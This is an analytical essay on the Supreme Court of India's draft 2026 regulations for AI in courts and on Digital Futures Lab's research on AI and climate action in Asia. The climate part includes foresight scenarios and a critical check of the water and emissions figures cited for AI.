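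The Supreme Court published its own proposal on 3 June 2026, ten weeks after the launch. An AI committee under Justice P. S. Narasimha prepared the draft, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026). The Leaflet's *The Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the draft is the court's first attempt to set rules for AI in Indian courts.

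Much of the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* resembles what *AI for Justice* recommended. Before a court may use a tool, someone must submit a technical and ethical impact assessment that covers its training data, its risks of bias and hallucination, and the procedures for redress. Each court must keep a register of its AI tools and audit them at least once a year. Courts must tell the parties when AI materially assists in a way that may affect their proceedings. The draft also bans some uses, including software that scores an accused person's risk of fleeing or reoffending. The draft cites no sources, so the resemblance does not show that *AI for Justice* influenced it.

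There are also some important differences:

- **Burden of proof.** The authors of *AI for Justice* want a court to explain why it needs AI before adopting it. Under the draft, the presumption is in favour of "responsible adoption", and a court that refuses a tool must give its reasons in writing.
- **Readiness.** The required assessment covers the tool but not whether the court has the staff and equipment to supervise it.
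- **Audits.** The authors want third-party audits. The draft requires audits to be "in-house" and forbids courts to share source code or data for an audit outside their premises, though this may leave room for an outside expert who comes to the court.
- **Litigants' choice.** The authors would let litigants opt out of AI or restrict its use in their cases. The draft contains no such right.

One of Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R's main criticisms is of the presumption, which they argue reverses the usual burden for risky technology without evidence that AI improves judicial outcomes. They also read it as an instruction to officials to use AI. That reading goes a little too far, because the draft tells courts to look for tools that "demonstrably" help and still requires an assessment before approval. But they are right about the burden, which would fall on the cautious judge. They also object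 that the draft leaves liability to supplier contracts and official discretion, and lets officials skip verification for any reason they record.

Kerala's transcripts show how this could work. The draft allows automated transcription if a designated officer reviews each transcript and certifies its accuracy. It classes the recording of evidence as part of adjudication, so transcription would not qualify for the exemption from checking for reliable administrative tools. But the draft gives litigants an express right to apply to the court only for harm from a prohibited use, and transcription is permitted. A witness whose transcript omitted the word "not" could rely on the ordinary law, or on a complaints procedure if the High Court chose to create one. Much of the problem that Aneja and Mathew called organised irresponsibility would therefore remain.

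Aneja, Lusigi and Surya Prakash mention the draft only in passing in ThePrint. They use the report to list questions a court should answer before deploying any AI tool: who monitors accuracy, how much error is tolerable for which tasks, what happens when the system fails, and who is liable. The draft is fairly clear about who monitors accuracy, but leaves tolerable error to later standards. It also requires a fallback plan so that work can continue by hand if the system fails.

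The Supreme Court extended the deadline for comments on the draft regulations from 20 June to 15 July 2026. Aneja and her co-writers still described them as a draft in their piece, which appeared after the July ruling on invented precedents. A final version would take effect in a state only when the chief justice of its High Court brought it into force. Courts there would then have a year to review the tools they already use. If Kerala's chief justice brought it into force at the start of 2027, the deadline for reviewing Adalat AI there would be the start of 2028, more than two years after the order to use it.

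## AI and climate action in Asia

### The project and its method

Mathew's climate research began in 2023 with AI + Climate Futures in Asia, a project the Rockefeller Foundation commissioned from Digital Futures Lab (DFL). From February to November, the researchers studied farming, energy and disaster response in India, China, Singapore, Bangladesh, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia and Japan, according to DFL's publication of the same name. Much earlier research came from a few industrialised economies and focused on what particular products might achieve. DFL thought this could hide wider effects, such as lost livelihoods.

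DFL recruited a network of experts to supply local knowledge. They included a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, the head of a climate fund in Bangladesh and a climate investor from Vietnam, which was not one of the nine countries. Nobody on the published list represents Japan.

The team used foresight because little was known about how AI and climate change would interact in the region. In August 2023 it held a two-and-a-half-day workshop in New Delhi. Participants first chose drivers of change that were important but uncertain, then worked out how these might interact. Digital Futures Lab's *Future Scenarios* presents the results as stories about possible worlds, not predictions. There are two briefs, each with a pessimistic story called Fractured Futures and an optimistic one called Hopeful Tomorrows.

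The 18 participants listed in the climate data brief came from universities, non-profits, investors, aid agencies and companies, including Google. The list has no farmers and no officials from the nine governments, although the briefs are largely about what should happen to farmers and what governments should do.

### *Counting Climate 2035*

*Counting Climate 2035*, the brief Mathew worked on, is about who will collect climate data in Asia, who will be able to use it and on what terms. Companies already held much of the useful data in 2023 and were reluctant to share it. Aneja and her co-author wrote for The Rockefeller Foundation that companies collected data mainly where they could make money, for instance on energy efficiency, and tended to leave out the people most exposed to disasters. Many governments lacked the equipment to collect such data regularly, though several were building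 open data platforms.

The pessimistic story extends these conditions to 2035. Worsening disasters lead to a new international agency, C35, which collects and shares climate data. C35 depends on selling its datasets, so it collects what buyers want, and technology companies outbid non-profits. Cyberattacks on open registries linked to identity and payment systems then lock people and businesses out of many services at once, and companies retreat into private data clubs. Insurers use AI predictions to declare some regions uninsurable. Pilot projects for vulnerable communities end when the philanthropic money runs out, because local governments never took ownership of them.

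In the optimistic story, a pandemic brought on by climate change leaves many children chronically ill, and public anger forces leaders to act. A new central institution grants access to data based on who is asking and why, on terms set by the communities most affected. A tax on data companies pays for the institutions that look after the data. Communities collect their own data to fill gaps, and some use drones and maps to reclaim land rights.

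Both futures have a central data agency, so they differ mostly in who funds it and who sets its terms. An agency that depends on sales for its income has little reason to measure flooding in a village that can't buy the results. This seems to be the most useful implication of the exercise, and it doesn't depend on the cyberattacks or the pandemic. The authors conclude that the purposes people use data for matter more than whether the data is open. Mathew's 2025 article on court records raises a similar concern about openness by default.

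The optimistic story is less convincing about how Asia would get there. It depends on a catastrophe to create the political will, and then heavily on trust. In the story, people rarely opt out of data collection, and the opacity of AI systems matters less because trust is high. But people can trust a system that is harming them, especially if they can't see how it works.

In the workshop's optimistic scenario, protesters vandalise and burn data centres in the late 2020s after companies take community land. In February 2026, communities in Johor, a Malaysian data centre hub, protested about the water its data centres use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The workshop had identified a real source of conflict, though the protests don't make its scenario a forecast.

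The second brief, *Smart Farms 2035*, applies the same method to agriculture. In its pessimistic story, technology companies buy up small farms and most farmers become contract labourers. Yields improve for a few years while crop diversity collapses. In the optimistic one, local research institutes manage farm data, community centres design tools for smallholders, and a regional observatory certifies commercial products.

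The project also produced advice for philanthropies and development agencies. Digital Futures Lab's *Recommendations* proposes funding local data collection, research into greener computing and ongoing evaluation, because there was "almost no evidence" of what AI climate projects had achieved. It also warns that AI can divert money from less flashy tools.

### The op-ed

Aneja and Mathew made the argument for a general audience in a Hindustan Times op-ed soon after the COP28 climate conference in late 2023. In the op-ed, which Digital Futures Lab has republished, they accept that AI can help. They cite the company ClimateAI, which predicted that heat and drought would cut tomato output in Maharashtra by 30%. Producers switched to hardier seeds and, according to the op-ed, averted a shortage.

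They make four proposals:

1. **Start from what communities need.** They cite IIT Delhi's CoRE Stack, which consults communities about groundwater and forests, then helps them add technology to their traditional practices and find funding.
2. **Build smaller, local models.** A system that advises on rice bred for cold climates will need very different parameters in the tropics. Smaller models with carefully chosen data are also easier to audit.
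3. **Assess AI's environmental impact.** Standard measurements would let a buyer compare an AI tool with a low-tech solution or with no technology at all.
4. **Check whether the tools work.** There are many pilots but few comprehensive reports of their effects, and some scientific findings made with AI have proved impossible to reproduce.

The fourth proposal applies to their own tomato example. To know that the prediction averted a shortage, someone would have to estimate what farmers would have planted without it and how that crop would have done. The op-ed doesn't cite such an estimate.

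They also report that nickel mining cleared 76,301 hectares of forest in Indonesia, but they don't say how much of the nickel went into data centres. Most of the world's nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries, so AI is probably responsible for only a small part of that damage.

The proposals don't depend much on these examples. The third and fourth work best together, since a buyer needs to know both how much a flood warning system harms the environment and whether it warns people in time.

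### Mathew's own views

In her late 2024 interview with Goethe-Institut, Mathew said it was difficult to call AI purely beneficial or harmful for the climate. She saw much of its potential in monitoring, such as tracking deforestation and pollution or assessing flood risk, but considered its long-term effectiveness uncertain. She was more critical of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had suggested building more AI data centres on the grounds that the world was already going to miss its climate goals. Mathew said such arguments should not distract from the central problem, which she saw as a kind of economic growth that puts humans above everything else.

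She gave the siting of solar and wind plants as an example of a good climate goal that could still hurt people. AI can find the best locations, but forest communities may depend on that land for food and income. Suppose a program ranks plots by sunshine, slope and distance to the grid. A forest clearing where people graze animals may rank first because the data doesn't include grazing. Planners could correct this by asking the people who live there, but not by collecting more accurate sunshine data. A human planner can make the same mistake, but a program's ranking may look more objective than it is.

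Mathew wants data collection to follow two sets of principles, FAIR and CARE, from the start. FAIR data is findable, accessible, interoperable (it works with other systems) and reusable. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and came out of Indigenous data rights movements.

FAIR and CARE can conflict. If a village maps its springs and publishes the map in a standard format, the data is FAIR, and both hydrologists and bottling companies can download it. Under CARE, the village could refuse the companies. Aneja and her Rockefeller co-author say the A in CARE stands for "accountability", but Mathew's "authority to control" is the stronger idea because it lets a community refuse before anything goes wrong. She doesn't discuss who speaks for a village when its residents disagree, which is one of the harder practical questions.

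### Checking the environmental figures

Mathew told the Goethe-Institut that 5 to 50 ChatGPT prompts use around 500 ml of water. The op-ed has almost the same figure. The estimate comes from Shaolei Ren's team at the University of California, Riverside, via a news story in Fortune (2023). Neowin's *ChatGPT 'drinks' half a litre of water for every 20 prompts* reported an earlier version of the estimate, 20 to 50 prompts. The current version of the team's paper, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), puts it at roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses.

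The estimate is for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Li and colleagues assume that each request uses 0.004 kWh of electricity at the server and add up the water that evaporates at the data centre and at power stations:

water = server energy × (on-site water per kWh + overhead × power-station water per kWh)

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by what its servers use. For Microsoft's average American data centre, water use per request is 0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142), or about 0.017 litres. Half a litre therefore covers about 30 requests, but the number varies a lot by place.

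| Location | Water at the data centre (ml per request) | Water at power stations (ml per request) | Requests per 500 ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington state | 3.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |
| India (projected) | 0 | 19.7 | 25.4 |
| Indonesia (projected) | 7.6 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| US average | 2.2 | 14.7 | 29.6 |
| Ireland | 0.1 | 7.0 | 70.4 |

Aneja and Mathew expected data centres in warm parts of Asia to need more cooling water. The Indonesian figure fits this, but the Indian data centre was due to use none on site. It also had the highest electricity overhead of the locations in the paper, so part of the environmental impact of cooling would move to the power station.

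Newer measurements of simple prompts are much lower. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.26 ml of water, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks. At that rate, 500 ml would cover about 1,900 prompts. But Google counted only cooling water at the data centre, so its figure should be compared with the 2.2 ml in the table, which is about eight times as much. Adding power-station water, using Li and colleagues' figures for Google's water efficiency and the American grid, brings a Gemini prompt to a little over 1 ml, so 500 ml would cover somewhat more than 400 prompts. This is a rough calculation for a different model from a different company, but Mathew's figure is clearly far too high for an ordinary chatbot prompt today.

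It may be too low for some other uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation, reasoning and agents that carry out long tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of a 2026 report. If water use rises in proportion, a single agent task could consume half a litre.

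In the op-ed, Aneja and Mathew cite the IEA for the claim that data centres contribute 1–1.5% of global greenhouse gas emissions. But the 1–1.5% in the IEA's *Data Centres and Data Transmission Networks* is a share of electricity use, not emissions, and it applies to data centres and networks separately. Their combined emissions in 2020 were 0.9% of energy-related emissions, or 0.6% of all greenhouse gas emissions. In the interview, Mathew said that data centres and transmission networks together contribute 1–2%, which is about two to three times the IEA's share of all emissions. The op-ed and interview figures also cover everything data centres and networks do, including video streaming and email, not just AI.

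More recent estimates are also small. In 2025 the IEA put data centres' emissions from electricity at 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). That is about 0.4% of the world's total of 41.6 billion tonnes. The IEA expects around 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. It expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030, from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours.

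In their op-ed, Aneja and Mathew cite a projection that AI worldwide would use 85–134 TWh a year by 2027. That figure looks low, because Li and colleagues cite a later American report projecting that AI servers in the United States alone will use more than 150–300 TWh in 2028.

So does the argument survive? I̶n̶ part, the claim that AI is already a large source of global emissions doesn't.

The case for choosing AI's uses carefully is stronger, because total demand is growing and the effects are concentrated in particular places. In the United States, the West and Southwest have roughly 20% of the servers but around 70% of the industry's water scarcity footprint, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026). Fewer than a third of data centre operators measure how efficiently they use water, which supports the op-ed's third proposal.

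Chatbot figures are also a poor guide to the energy use of the climate tools that Mathew studies. A model that finds floods in satellite images may use far less energy than a chatbot, or more, so its use has to be measured. In early 2025, Aneja similarly advised policymakers in *Towards Sustainable AI for Climate Action* to treat consumption figures with caution and to distinguish between types of AI.

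### Could the benefits outweigh the footprint?

The International Energy Agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. AI can also forecast solar and wind output, which makes it easier to add renewables to a grid. The energy estimate doesn't include the benefits of AI for climate adaptation, such as cyclone warnings that may save many lives without saving any electricity.

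In 2025 the IEA called fears that AI would accelerate climate change "overstated", according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*. But the IEA's figures left out emissions from making chips and the steel and cement used in data centres.

There are two main reasons to doubt the savings. Companies and grid operators are adopting the tools slowly, for lack of digital skills and usable data. Economic growth driven by AI could also cancel out the savings. The IEA estimates that it could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, about as much as the tools might save. *Counting Climate 2035* describes a version of this problem, in which AI makes production and mining more efficient and so increases both.

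Even a large net saving from AI wouldn't justify every use of it. A cement works can use AI to tune its kiln without anyone using it to generate videos, so the benefits of tuning kilns don't justify generating videos. Savings at a factory elsewhere also wouldn't compensate a town in Johor for its water. Aneja and Mathew's proposal to compare each tool with its alternatives therefore seems more useful than a single verdict on AI and the climate.

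### Code Green and public events

Mathew has taken these questions to a wider audience through Code Green, a newsletter and podcast that she helps to research and curate. Digital Futures Lab lists farming, wildlife conservation, energy, critical minerals, transport and cities among its subjects. The series gives a fair amount of room to both sides of the argument over AI's role in climate action. One episode features Cindy Lin, an ethnographer of environmental data, and Sherif Elsayed-Ali, a climate AI entrepreneur. Its highlights include AI's potential to cut emissions from cement and developers' habit of overlooking AI's energy and water needs.

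*GeoAI meets Climate Action*, a Code Green newsletter issue that Mathew co-curated, describes mapping projects in Indonesia and Malaysia. In Indonesia, Peta Bencana makes flood maps from geospatial data, social media posts and checks by government agencies. The issue also reports that Indigenous people in Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo, map their own land to resist palm oil plantations and have presented the maps as evidence in court.

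The curators also discuss a compromise on open data. A Norwegian programme provides commercial satellite images of the tropics without the usual restrictions, but only for non-commercial work such as protecting forests.

 That resembles the access by purpose in Hopeful Tomorrows, without needing a pandemic first.

Mathew's RightsCon panel in Taipei was also about GeoAI. According to Digital Futures Lab, the speakers discussed how low- and middle-income countries could use geospatial data, the ethical and technical risks, and how different disciplines and affected communities could work together. Her workshop with Sasha John at Science Gallery Bengaluru introduced members of the public to the foresight approach used in the two briefs.
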